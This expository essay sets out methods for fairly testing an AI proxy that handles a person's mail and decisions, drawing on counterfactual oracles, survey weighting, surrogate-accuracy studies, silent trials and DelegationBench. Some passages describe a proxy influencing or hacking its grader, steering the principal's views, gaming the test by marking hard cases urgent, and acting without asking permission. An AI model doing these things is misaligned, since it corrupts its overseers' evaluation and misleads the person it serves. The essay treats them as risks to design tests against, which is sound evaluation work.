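The tester wants to know what the principal would have chosen without the proxy's influence, so the deferred decisions are the right ones to score. When the principal ratifies a choice the proxy has made, that choice affects her judgment of it, as a published forecast can affect the outcome in a way a hidden one can't.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the oracle in machine learning terms and pointed out that Christiano's proposal was the same idea applied to predicting people. Two of Dai's conditions apply directly to testing a proxy. The first is independent labelling, which means that the oracle's output doesn't influence whoever supplies the correct answer. The labeller may see the question, but the output stays in a protected system until scoring. The second is random selection,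 made after the oracle has answered.

Dai also requires the oracle to keep learning, which isn't necessary for a test. If the proxy learns from the principal's answer to the choir, that case is still scored fairly, because the proxy had already committed to its choice. But the month's score then measures a proxy that was changing and benefited from her corrections.

Independence is easy to lose by accident. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because people would read its answer and the influence would return. Similarly, the principal shouldn't ask another AI assistant what to tell the choir, especially one built on the same model as her proxy. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles* describes a related problem when several people run their own oracles with separate random draws. One oracle's answer may be hidden while the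 others' remain visible, so the oracles can still learn from each other's influence. If the principal's husband also has a proxy, its messages about a shared decision could reveal what hers was likely to choose.

The proxy's earlier decisions also affect the later cases. Suppose it agrees to a talk in Leeds that the principal would have turned down, and the choice of hotel is then drawn for the sample. If she picks the same hotel as the proxy, the test records a match, even though she would rather not have gone. The agreement rate therefore describes single decisions, given everything that came before them. A proxy could match her on most of those decisions and still leave her with a month quite unlike the one she would have arranged.

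### When the proxy can affect the grading

In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the grading system is part of the physical world and that the oracle's output can affect it. Turner argued that making the grading system very hard to hack doesn't solve this, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the output sat in a memory buffer and a simple program compared it with an independent label.

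Christiano replied by arguing that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't optimize for hacking the grader. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its error. He saw the remaining danger as a problem of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model pursues the goal that its training rewards. Dai then explained that this is hard to check because a model that tries to match the label and a model that tries to get a good grade behave identically as long as neither tampers with the grading. Dai later added that even a model trying to match the label might do so by changing the label, and concluded that the problem was harder than it had first seemed.

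The objection is weaker when the tester uses the sample only for scoring. Training feeds the grade back into the model many times and can reinforce a trick that raises it, whereas a score that never returns to the proxy has no such effect. But the proxy may have already learned to please evaluators during its original training. And if a developer tests 20 versions of a proxy and sells the one with the highest score, that selection also favors versions that can influence the grading, though far more weakly than training would.

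In a deferred case, the label is the principal's own answer, and a proxy that runs her mail has many chances to influence it, even without tampering. If the proxy would refuse the singer and has spent two weeks reminding her how busy she is, she is more likely to refuse too. The tester can block the direct routes by having the separate program assemble the case file, send it through a channel the proxy can't access, and store both answers, but these steps don't remove the effect of the proxy's ordinary messages. The test can't distinguish a proxy that predicts her wishes from one that has gradually changed them, so the principal may want to limit what it writes to her while she is away.

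### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

The principal will probably want to check important decisions more often than routine ones. Suppose a rule she wrote before leaving classifies 900 of the month's 1,000 decisions as routine and 100 as high-stakes. The program selects each routine decision with 5% probability and each high-stakes decision with 50% probability, which produces 45 routine cases and 50 high-stakes cases. The proxy matches her in 42 of the routine cases (93%) and 35 of the high-stakes cases (70%).

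Pooling the two groups gives 77 matches in 95 cases, or 81%. This is a biased estimate of the proxy's agreement rate, because high-stakes decisions make up a tenth of the month's total but more than half of the sample. The figure also changes with the sampling plan. If she had checked all 100 high-stakes decisions and the proxy had matched her in 70, the pooled figure would have been 77% for the same proxy.

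To correct this, let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the proxy's choice in decision *i* matches hers and 0 if it doesn't. The true agreement rate over *N* decisions is

*A* = (1/*N*) Σ *y<sub>i</sub>*.

She learns *y<sub>i</sub>* only for the selected decisions. Let *I<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the draw selects decision *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let π<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability of selection. The estimator divides each observed result by that probability:

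*Â* = (1/*N*) Σ *I<sub>i</sub>* *y<sub>i</sub>* / π<sub>*i*</sub>.

Because the draw doesn't depend on whether the two answers match, *I<sub>i</sub>* averages π<sub>*i*</sub> over many repetitions of the draw. Each term therefore averages π<sub>*i*</sub>*y<sub>i</sub>*/π<sub>*i*</sub> = *y<sub>i</sub>*, and *Â* averages *A*. In other words, each selected routine decision stands for 20 decisions and each selected high-stakes decision stands for two. In the example,

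*Â* = (42 × 20 + 35 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 910 ÷ 1,000 = 91%.

The 91% is an estimate of how often the proxy matched her over the whole month. She should still look at the two groups separately, because the overall figure doesn't show that agreement was only 70% on the decisions she cares about most.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how much it helps to know the selection probabilities when using this weighting method, which it credits to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). The paper measures how faithfully a language model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches an answer, and tests how the results change when only correctly solved problems are included. Nobody had set each problem's chance of being included, so the paper estimated it from the number of steps in the problem. Weighting by those estimates removed only 23% of the gap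 between the selected problems and the full set, and a more flexible estimate removed 34%. With random deferral, the tester sets the probabilities and doesn't have to estimate them.

The draws in the example selected exactly the expected number of cases. Usually they won't, and the formula can then give an estimate above 100%. If the draw selected 54 routine cases and the proxy matched her in 50, the estimate would be (1,000 + 70) ÷ 1,000, or 107%. The Hájek estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the selected cases' weights instead of *N*. Here the weights add up to 54 × 20 + 50 × 2 = 1,180, and the estimate is 1,070 ÷ 1,180, or 91%.

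Unequal weights make the overall estimate less precise. One extra mismatch lowers the estimate by two points if it is among the routine cases, but by only 0.2 if it is among the high-stakes cases. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*², where *w* is each case's weight, is about 55, so these 95 cases are about as informative as 55 equally weighted ones.

A tester could also group decisions by the proxy's stated confidence instead of by a rule about stakes, if the proxy recorded its confidence before the draw. The estimate would still be right on average even if the confidence figures were poor, because the tester would know each decision's chance of selection. That chance must be above zero for every decision. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) used a similar grouping. Three language models judged whether administrative texts described research, and the researchers grouped the texts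 by the models' votes before drawing a sample for people to label. But 391 texts had no chance of selection, so no weighting could make the sample represent them.

### Decisions that change or cannot wait

Suppose the proxy chooses a £140 train ticket at ten in the morning, and the draw selects the case for deferral. By the time the principal opens the message at six, the ticket costs £190. She would have bought it at £140 but won't at £190. If the program records only her refusal, it counts a disagreement caused by the delay.

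She should therefore answer twice. First she decides from the frozen case file, and the program uses this answer for the score. Then she sees the current price and decides what to do. This order keeps the new price from influencing her first answer, though she has still lost the cheaper ticket.

The principal may take longer to answer as the month goes on. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier part of each person's record to 13.5 hours in the later part. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the changes spent longer in a queue, not because people read them more slowly.

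Some decisions can't wait even an hour. A bank may want to know within ten minutes whether a payment is genuine. The principal can set the selection probability to zero for anything due within, say, four hours, but if 80 of the 1,000 decisions were that urgent, the score would cover only the other 920. The deadline should come from the case itself, because a proxy that judged urgency could keep difficult decisions out of the test by treating them as urgent.

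Alternatively, she can follow Christiano's original version for urgent cases, in which the proxy acts at once and she answers later from the case file without learning what it did, as she would when replaying logged cases after her return. This keeps urgent decisions in the test, but the proxy's choice has consequences that she might discover before she answers. For the slower cases, she needs a rule for deferrals that she doesn't answer in time. Letting the proxy's choice go ahead may be sensible, but her silence shouldn't count as a match.

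### Interruptions and hasty answers

In the example, the principal receives 95 decisions in 30 days, or about three a day. At five minutes each, they would take her almost eight hours, possibly during a holiday.

Psychologists have studied similar interruptions with the experience sampling method, in which people answer short questionnaires during their daily lives, often when a phone prompts them at random times. *Development of an open-source solution to facilitate the use of one-button wearables* notes that a heavy burden can lead to poorer data, more missing answers and more dropouts. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* reports that people who received more prompts felt more burdened but didn't answer a smaller share of them. An earlier study by Eisele and colleagues compared three questionnaires a day with nine and found no difference even in perceived burden,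 possibly because the group with nine earned twice as much. Three decisions a day seems manageable by comparison, though reading an email thread takes longer than reporting a mood.

People can also respond to every prompt without paying much attention. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes a small study in which participants coped with months of prompts by answering quickly, and their answers became more neutral over time. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among a programming agent's permission requests. Overall, 13.6% refused it, but the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Yu and colleagues found a slower change over months. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while their average number of comments per review fell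 from 1.01 to 0.79. The agents' code may have improved during that time, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

The testers and code reviewers were judging what an AI system had proposed, so the hasty ones tended to agree with it. A principal making a blinded decision has no proposal to approve, and haste will usually lower the proxy's score instead. Suppose there are two options in each case and a share *h* of her answers are no better than coin flips. If the proxy matches her careful answers at a rate of *a*, the expected agreement rate is

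*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*/2.

With *a* at 91% and *h* at 20%, the proxy would score about 83%. But haste can raise the score if she and the proxy favor the same easy answer. For example, a tired principal who refuses every request will agree very often with a proxy that refuses most of them. The tester can look for signs of this by checking whether her answers become faster or more uniform over the month.

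Christiano expected random consultation to make people more careful, because someone who answers only a few cases can think longer about each. He also suggested recording the context of a decision and testing whether an AI system or a human better predicts the result of long deliberation. If the proxy disagrees with an answer the principal gave in 20 seconds at an airport, it may have predicted what she would have decided with more time.

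She can make hasty answers less likely by dealing with the day's cases in one sitting, at an hour she chooses. This can delay a decision by up to a day, so it suits the choir's request better than the train ticket. She can also select fewer routine decisions. If she selected 2% of them instead of 5%, she would expect 18 instead of 45, and each would count for 50 decisions in the estimate.

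## Having the principal decide held-out cases without seeing the proxy's choice

Random deferral only works if someone can reach the principal, who may be at sea or recovering from an operation. Held-out cases require no contact with her while she is away. Nobody acts on her answers, so she can decide the cases whenever it suits her, with no deadline.

The cases can come from written scenarios like those used for sealed predictions, from decisions the principal made before she had a proxy, or from decisions the proxy made while she was away. For the last kind, she takes a sample of the logged decisions when she returns and decides each from its case file before she reads the log.

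Decisions the principal made before the proxy existed are better evidence of her wishes than her answers to written scenarios, because she made them with real money and friendships at stake, and no proxy could have influenced them. However, she often relied on information that no file contains. If she refused a dinner because of something her sister said on the phone, the proxy has no access to that, and a mismatch reveals little about its judgment. She should review the past cases and drop any that depended on such information before the proxy answers them.

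Replayed cases come closest to what the principal wants to know, because the proxy actually made those decisions for her. They are also the easiest to spoil, because the proxy's choices have had up to a month to affect the people and things around her.

### Replaying the log

Suppose the principal returns from her 30 days away to a log of 1,000 decisions and has agreed to replay 60 of them.

1. Before she leaves, she and the tester fix the number of cases, the matching rule and the kinds of case to leave out.
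2. Each time the proxy decides something, a separate program freezes the case file and stores the proxy's choice somewhere else.
3. At the end of the month, the program draws 60 cases at random and gives her the files without the choices.
4. She works through them in date order, before she opens her mail, her bank statement or the log. For each case she writes down what she would have done, how sure she is, and whether she already knows what the proxy did.
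5. The tester compares the answers. Only then does she read the log.

The principal needs to decide the cases in date order because later files contain the results of the proxy's earlier choices. If the proxy accepted a talk in Leeds, for example, the hotel file would reveal that, so she must decide on the talk before she reads it.

The fourth step is the hardest to follow because a principal who has been away for a month wants to read her mail, which is full of results. At five minutes a case, the replay takes five hours, so a long flight home would be a good time for it.

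### What she learns before she answers

Some consequences of the proxy's choices will reach the principal anyway. For example, her nephew might call to thank her for the telescope, or a colleague might mention that he is looking forward to her talk. If her landlord threatened to raise the rent and she has heard nothing more, she may also infer from the silence that the proxy settled the matter.

The tester can report the agreement rate with and without the cases in which the principal said she already knew the proxy's choice. Including them counts some ratification of the proxy's choices as independent agreement. But excluding them removes mainly decisions that left traces, such as buying a telescope, so the remaining cases overrepresent decisions like leaving a newsletter unanswered.

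Hindsight can bias the principal's decisions even when she doesn't know what the proxy chose. Suppose the proxy accepted an invitation to Leeds, and a rail strike then stranded everyone who travelled there that week. The case file doesn't mention a strike, because nobody expected one, but she heard about it on the news. When she reads the invitation now, she feels sure she would have refused, and she may even believe she would have foreseen the strike. Hindsight lowers the proxy's score in this case but raises it when events favor the proxy's choice, so the tester can't correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment. Replaying the cases soon helps, as does having her note anything relevant she has learned since each one. Written scenarios about events that haven't happened avoid the problem altogether.

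### Who words the question

A summary written by the proxy can reveal its choice, as it can in random deferral. The proxy's list of options may also omit what the principal would have done, such as offering to give the Leeds talk by video. She should therefore work from the original messages and answer in her own words. Someone who doesn't know the proxy's choice can then sort her answers under the matching rule.

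Blinding can fail earlier, while the principal is teaching the proxy her preferences. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to represent them in decisions about end-of-life care. Over five rounds, nine of them revised at least one of the preferences they had given it. After a scenario about resuscitation, one participant sharply lowered two settings, for how much pain and how much cost to accept. The paper describes the participants and the agent as influencing each other. The participants may have understood their wishes better by the end, but an answer someone works out with the agent can't serve as an independent check on it. The principal should answer her held-out cases away from the proxy, and if training it takes weeks, she should answer them after the training.

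The same objection applies to a proposal by Ballantyne and Style, which *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes with approval. An AI system would fill in a person's advance directive, and the person would approve or edit it while still able to. That might produce more directives, and perhaps better ones. But nobody could later use the directive to measure the system's accuracy, because the person would have seen the system's predictions before approving it.

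### Answers the proxy already has

If the choir also asked for a room last year, the principal's reply is in her sent mail. A proxy that searches the mailbox will find it and match her decision without predicting anything. Deleting the reply doesn't prevent this, because the choir's thank-you note and the calendar entry contain the same answer.

Using a cut-off date is safer. For each past case, the tester gives a copy of the proxy only the records dated before the principal made her decision. The copy then has everything it could properly have known about her at the time, but not her decision or anything that followed from it. This doesn't work if a developer has trained the model on her correspondence, because the tester can't remove individual emails from a trained model. In that case, the tester can score only decisions she made after the training ended.

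The principal can use decoys to detect whether the proxy has had access to her answers. She writes a few extra scenarios and files false answers to them with her real ones. For example, she might write that she would sell her late mother's piano. If a copy of the proxy chooses to sell the piano, it has probably read the file.

Held-out cases may also be unusable after one test. Many AI assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, so a proxy that has taken the test may remember it. Once the principal has told the proxy where it went wrong, those cases have become guidance, so she needs new ones for the next test.

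### How well relatives do

The medical studies of surrogates test human proxies in this way. The surrogate, usually a relative, predicts the patient's answers without seeing them. In one question, the patient imagines having spent months in a coma after a stroke, unlikely to wake, and says whether they would want doctors to try resuscitation if their heart stopped.

Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs and produced 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed by default, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

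The 68% depends heavily on the questions. More than nine in ten of the scenarios concerned treatment to save or prolong life, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a husband would choose his wife's train ticket. Accuracy varies even among medical questions. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs listed by Clayton and colleagues, it averaged 63% but ranged from 17% to 97% across scenarios. In a survey about strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates reached 96% on a treatment that nearly every patient wanted. A tester who picks the scenarios after seeing such results can produce almost any score.

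Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that 68% is too high for real emergencies, where relatives have to absorb medical facts while frightened and grieving.

### Predicting patients from data

A general rule can predict a patient's wishes about as well as a relative who knows the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues used survey results to write a rule predicting that any patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures exceed surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

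The rule reaches 78.5% by predicting what most people want, without using any information about the individual patient, so its errors fall on those who want something else. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a hopeless coma. The rule predicts this preference for everyone, including people who would want to be kept alive. A proxy that has learned nothing about a principal might still have a high agreement rate with her if her tastes are conventional. If her tastes are unusual, she should include held-out cases where she disagrees with most people.

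In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built what they describe as the first working patient preference predictor trained with machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in medical records, and a third added details of the person's own preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, measured by fivefold cross-validation, in which the data are split into five parts and each part is predicted by a model trained on the other four.

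Starke and colleagues showed that a model trained on many people's answers to a single question can predict how a new person will answer it. Their cross-validation kept the test answers hidden during training, as a fair test requires, but it held out people. A test of a principal's proxy has to hold out cases instead, because the proxy must answer many different questions for one person.

Two studies of GPT-4 resemble the proxy's task more closely, but their patients weren't real. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on health and cost. Given 28 of these choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied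 the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 was also more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously.

The follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, used 605 synthetic kidney patients with more varied preferences. Each patient chose between two donor kidneys six times, and GPT-4 had to predict one of those choices. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one other choice by the same patient and 80% after seeing five.

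A statistical model of preferences produced those kidney choices, so they weren't affected by boredom, misread questions or personal experience, as a patient's might be. The results therefore show that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern of trade-offs from a few examples, which a proxy needs to do, but not how well it would predict a living patient's choices. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better. The researchers in the kidney study had to refine their instructions because GPT-4 at first made predictions about the wrong choices. A tester may need to do the same with a proxy, but should use practice cases, because repeatedly adjusting the proxy and rechecking it against the held-out cases will gradually fit it to those cases.

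### The argument about incapacitated patients

Earp and colleagues want to go further than Starke's group by training a language model on one patient's own data, which they call a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Critics object that nobody could validate it. Earp and colleagues agree that validation would be difficult. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, the patient can't answer now, and a patient who dies or never recovers won't be able to answer later. A patient who does recover may give a different answer from the one they would have given before the illness, perhaps because the illness has changed them profoundly.

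They reply that these obstacles come from incapacity itself, so they affect every method of deciding for such a patient, including asking the family. They recommend comparing methods on the best evidence available. Researchers can put hypothetical scenarios to people who are still able to decide, then score the P4 and human surrogates against the same answers. Where possible, they can also study people who are close to losing capacity. The P4 would predict only from data from before the incapacity, and researchers would compare its predictions with what the patient said shortly before losing capacity and, if the patient recovered, after regaining it.

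This is a good reply to anyone who would reject the P4 and rely on relatives, but a weaker defence of any particular accuracy figure. Comparing two methods on the same flawed answers is fair only if the flaws affect both equally, and they may not. For example, if healthy people answer hypothetical questions with conventional opinions, this will help a predictor that has learned what most people say more than it helps a daughter who knows what her father is like when he is frightened.

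The NUS Medicine project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It omits the number of participants and whether they chose before seeing the prototype's suggestion. The system is designed to suggest choices and explain the values behind them, so seeing its suggestion first could have influenced what participants chose. Without knowing the order, nobody can compare the figure with the 68% for relatives.

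Of the four obstacles that Earp and colleagues list, only the worry about later answers applies to a principal who comes home able to decide. It is milder in her case, where the concern is hindsight and a month's change of mind. The comparative approach is still useful to her. She could ask her husband to decide the same 60 cases, also without seeing her answers. If the proxy matched her in 75% of them, that result would look much better if her husband matched her in 60% than if he matched her in 90%.

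### Silent trials

A tester can also avoid the consequences of the proxy's choices by not letting it act. Hospitals do this in a silent trial, or "shadow mode", in which a clinical AI runs on real patients as they arrive but the staff treating them don't see its output. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, give the example of a system for predicting a kidney blockage in infants. A silent trial exposed a drop in its performance without harming anyone. The drop occurred because the new patients differed in age, in the proportion of left and right kidneys, and in the format of their data.

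The principal could run a prospective test in the month before she leaves. She handles her affairs as usual, while the proxy receives the same messages and records what it would do. Her decisions are real, and they are blinded without extra effort because she never sees the proxy's choices. If the tester makes the proxy commit to each choice before she replies, her answers can't have leaked to it, because they don't exist yet.

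A test that hides the system's output still needs someone to collect the right answers. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial system silently on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester to decide which of its findings should move a patient up the queue. They didn't establish which of those patients had cancer, but assumed that 1% had a detectable one. They measured detection on a separate set of 1,282 confirmed cancers, of which the system caught 95.9% with the final selection of findings.

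The assumption was reasonable for their purpose. Cancer is rare enough that the estimated share of healthy patients correctly left in the ordinary queue stays close to 79% whether the true prevalence is 0.5% or 2%. The 95.9%, however, wasn't a held-out score, because clinicians chose the final findings after seeing how common each was in the same two groups of X-rays. The confirmed cases also included only cancers where the original radiology report had noted something abnormal, so the figure doesn't measure whether the system catches cancers that radiologists miss.

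The program has to record what the principal did with every message, including the ones she ignored, because she can't assume her answers the way Bramley's team assumed a cancer rate. If she sets a rule in advance, such as "no reply within seven days counts as declining," the program can count her silence as an answer.

Silent trials also leave out what happens when people use the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) explains that these trials can test accuracy on incoming cases, reliability and speed, but can't establish that an AI system saves pathologists time, changes their decisions or helps patients. For that, researchers need to show some staff the output and compare the results. The paper cites a study in which three pathologists looked for cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Their average sensitivity was 81.2% unaided and 93.2% with AI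 assistance, though the difference was not statistically significant.

A silent trial leaves out the effects of the proxy's own conduct. Suppose that during the silent month the proxy would have accepted the talk in Leeds, but the principal turns it down. This counts as one mismatch, and the next day the proxy continues from her decision. It never has to book the hotel, discover the clash with her niece's wedding or apologise to the organisers, and nobody reacts to its tone. A silent trial can therefore give a fair agreement rate for single decisions but can't show whether the proxy would notice and repair its own mistakes. The principal is also at home throughout, and different decisions may arise when everyone knows she is away.

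### Judging an action and taking it

The result of a silent trial or a written scenario depends on how the tester finds out what the proxy would do. The easy method is to describe an action and ask the proxy whether it would take it. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested whether AI models' answers match what they do when they have to act.

The benchmark contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as moving a file to the trash. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged all the scenarios. They then received 48 of the scenarios again as tasks in a simulated environment with 15 tools, where they had to work out what to do themselves and could always ask the user.

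Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but ended only 4.2% of the tasks by asking the user anything. Its judgments also matched the human annotators' more closely than any other model's did. A principal who relied on a written test might wrongly conclude that such a proxy would consult her before paying a £900 deposit.

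Pochampally cautions that any of three differences could explain the drop: in the tasks, the models had no proposed action in front of them, the response format was different, and nothing mentioned permission. A general inability to follow rules probably doesn't explain it, since three of the models made the right decision at least 97% of the time when a written policy settled the matter. The gap appeared where the instruction left room for judgment, as a principal's instructions usually do. The models' judgments still had some predictive value, since each model was more likely to take an action if it had approved of it when asked.

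How the tester phrases the question also matters. When the models judged the same 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by between 4.2 and 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. A held-out score from a single format could mostly reflect that format.

The tester should let a copy of the proxy work on each case with its usual tools, in a duplicate of the mailbox that can't send anything or spend money. This makes scoring harder, because the proxy produces actions instead of choosing from fixed options. In *DelegationBench*, a strict program that required every detail of an action to match accepted 600 of 1,011 attempts. Two reviewers who didn't know which model had produced each action examined a sample of a slightly larger set and estimated that about 94% to 96% carried out the intended action. Most of the program's rejections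 were due to formatting differences. A person should therefore compare at least some of the proxy's actions with the principal's answers, without knowing which came from whom.

The principal could also write a few pairs of cases that differ in a single respect, such as the same invitation with and without a fee. If she decides the two cases differently and the proxy doesn't, the proxy has missed something she cares about. Pochampally wrote 48 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in this way, for example in whether the user could undo the action. A crude keyword rule, written after seeing the benchmark, agreed with the annotators in 69.1% of cases, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in 46% to 71%. The principal's pairs would be deliberately unrepresentative, so their results shouldn't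 count toward the month's agreement rate.

*DelegationBench* can't measure how often a proxy makes the decision its principal wants, because the scenarios are invented and the reference answers come from three computer science students judging a stranger's files and purchases.

### Randomising between blinded decision and ratification

The principal can use the replayed cases to measure her own *q*, the share of mismatches she approves once she sees them, instead of relying on the rough value from Schroeder's paid annotators.

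The program draws 120 cases from the log and randomly assigns half to each arm of the test, keeping cases from the same email thread together. In the blinded arm, the principal decides each case from its file alone. In the ratification arm, she also sees the proxy's choice and says whether it matches her wishes. She finishes the blinded cases first, because ratifying would teach her how the proxy tends to decide. She then takes a break so that fatigue doesn't make her more likely to agree with the proxy.

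Suppose the proxy matches her in 42 of the 60 blinded cases (70%) and she approves 54 of the 60 others (90%). Chance alone decided which cases went where, so the proxy should have been about equally good in both arms. Let *B* be the blinded rate, which estimates the true agreement rate *a*, and let *R* be the ratification rate, which estimates *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*. Then

*R* − *B* = (1 − *a*)*q*, and so *q* = (*R* − *B*) ÷ (1 − *B*).

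Here seeing the choice raised agreement by 20 points, so *q* is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. She approved about two thirds of the decisions she would have made differently. With only 60 cases in each arm, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 34 points for the difference and from about 22% to 86% for *q*. The formula also assumes that she approves every choice that matches her own. If a bad outcome leads her to reject some of these, the true *q* is higher.

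Some of the 20 points will come from cases where the proxy found something as good as her own idea or better, so they aren't all error. To see how many, she can review the 18 blinded cases where the proxy's choice differed from hers, after the tester has locked her answers, and mark each of its choices as worse than hers, as good or better. If she accepts six of the 18, that is 33%, against the 67% she seems to approve when she hasn't first made up her own mind. This would suggest that a good part of her approval comes from seeing the proxy's answer before she has one of her own, although she may also reject some choices because she has just committed to an answer and is defending it.

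The principal could also agree in advance that a few of the choices she is asked to ratify won't be the proxy's. If she approves most of these too, her approval carries little information. Wu's swapped responses worked similarly, except that Wu's participants had already made a choice.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) comes close to this design. People made a series of choices between two options, and the researchers fitted models of their preferences. They measured accuracy by leaving out one choice at a time and predicting it from the rest, so the answer already existed and no prediction had influenced it. Then they showed people predictions for other pairs and asked how accurate the predictions were. But they picked those pairs largely because two models disagreed about them, so the difference between the two results would mix the effect of seeing a prediction with the effect of facing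 an unusual pair. Randomly assigning pairs to be judged with or without the prediction avoids this problem.

The principal can use her estimate of *q* to correct later approval rates, but an imprecise estimate gives an imprecise correction. Suppose that after her next trip she has no time for a blinded test and approves 940 of 1,000 decisions. If *q* is still 67%, her 60 rejections are a third of the 180 true mismatches, and the proxy matched her 82% of the time. But if *q* could be anywhere from 22% to 86%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 92% down to 58%.

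## Scoring agreement against chance and the principal's own consistency

Even in a properly blinded test, the agreement rate can mislead. A proxy can score well because most of the decisions had an obvious answer, or badly because the principal would have answered some cases differently on another day. The tester has to allow for both before using the rate to judge how well the proxy predicts the principal's decisions.

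### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

The stroke survey in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* shows how much a raw agreement rate can overstate a surrogate's accuracy. Researchers asked 200 patients in an American emergency department, none of them there for a stroke, what treatment they would want if they had one. Each patient's companion, who hadn't heard the answers, then chose on the patient's behalf. The first choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment.

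| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chose the drug | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate refused it | 4 | 1 |

The pairs agreed in 192 of 200 cases, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient would almost always have guessed correctly by choosing it. Five patients didn't want it, and only one of their surrogates got that right.

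Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Chance here means that the two people answer independently, each keeping their overall frequency of yes and no. Patients and surrogates both chose the drug 97.5% of the time, so two unrelated people with those habits would both choose it in 0.975² of cases and both refuse it in 0.025². That makes *p*<sub>e</sub> 0.951, and

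κ = (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) = 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The surrogates scored below 0.2.

The researchers think kappa is unfair to their surrogates. When almost everyone gives the same answer, kappa can be low even though the pairs nearly always agree, which is known as the kappa paradox. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of people who say yes. This lowers chance agreement from 95% to 5%, so the same four numbers give an AC1 of 0.96 rather than a kappa of 0.18.

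A tester who wants to know how often patients would have received the treatment they wanted can use the 96% agreement without adjustment. Kappa comes closer to showing whether the surrogates knew anything about these particular patients, but it is unreliable here because it depends on so few people. If one more surrogate had recognised that a patient would refuse, kappa would have risen to 0.35.

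### Comparing the proxy with a simple rule

A comparison with a predictor that always gives the most common answer is easier to interpret. In the stroke survey, that predictor would have beaten the surrogates on all four questions.

| Choice | Surrogates | Commonest answer every time | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
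| Drug or a trial with fixed odds of each treatment | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or a trial whose odds shift towards the better treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the rule uses the most common answer among the same 200 patients whose answers it predicts. A hospital would have to learn that answer from an earlier survey. Likewise, the tester should write the rule before the test, using the principal's older decisions. If the test mixes mail, purchases and appointments, the rule can have a default for each kind of case, such as declining unpaid work, leaving newsletters unanswered and buying the brand she bought last time.

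Suppose the proxy matches the principal in 42 of 60 replayed cases (70%) and the rule matches her in 36 (60%). The proxy has then closed a quarter of the gap between the rule's score and a perfect score. If each case had two options, the proxy and the rule might have chosen differently in 14 cases, with the proxy right in ten and the rule right in four. Only these 14 cases provide evidence that the proxy is any better than a list of defaults, because the list would have given the same choice in the other 46.

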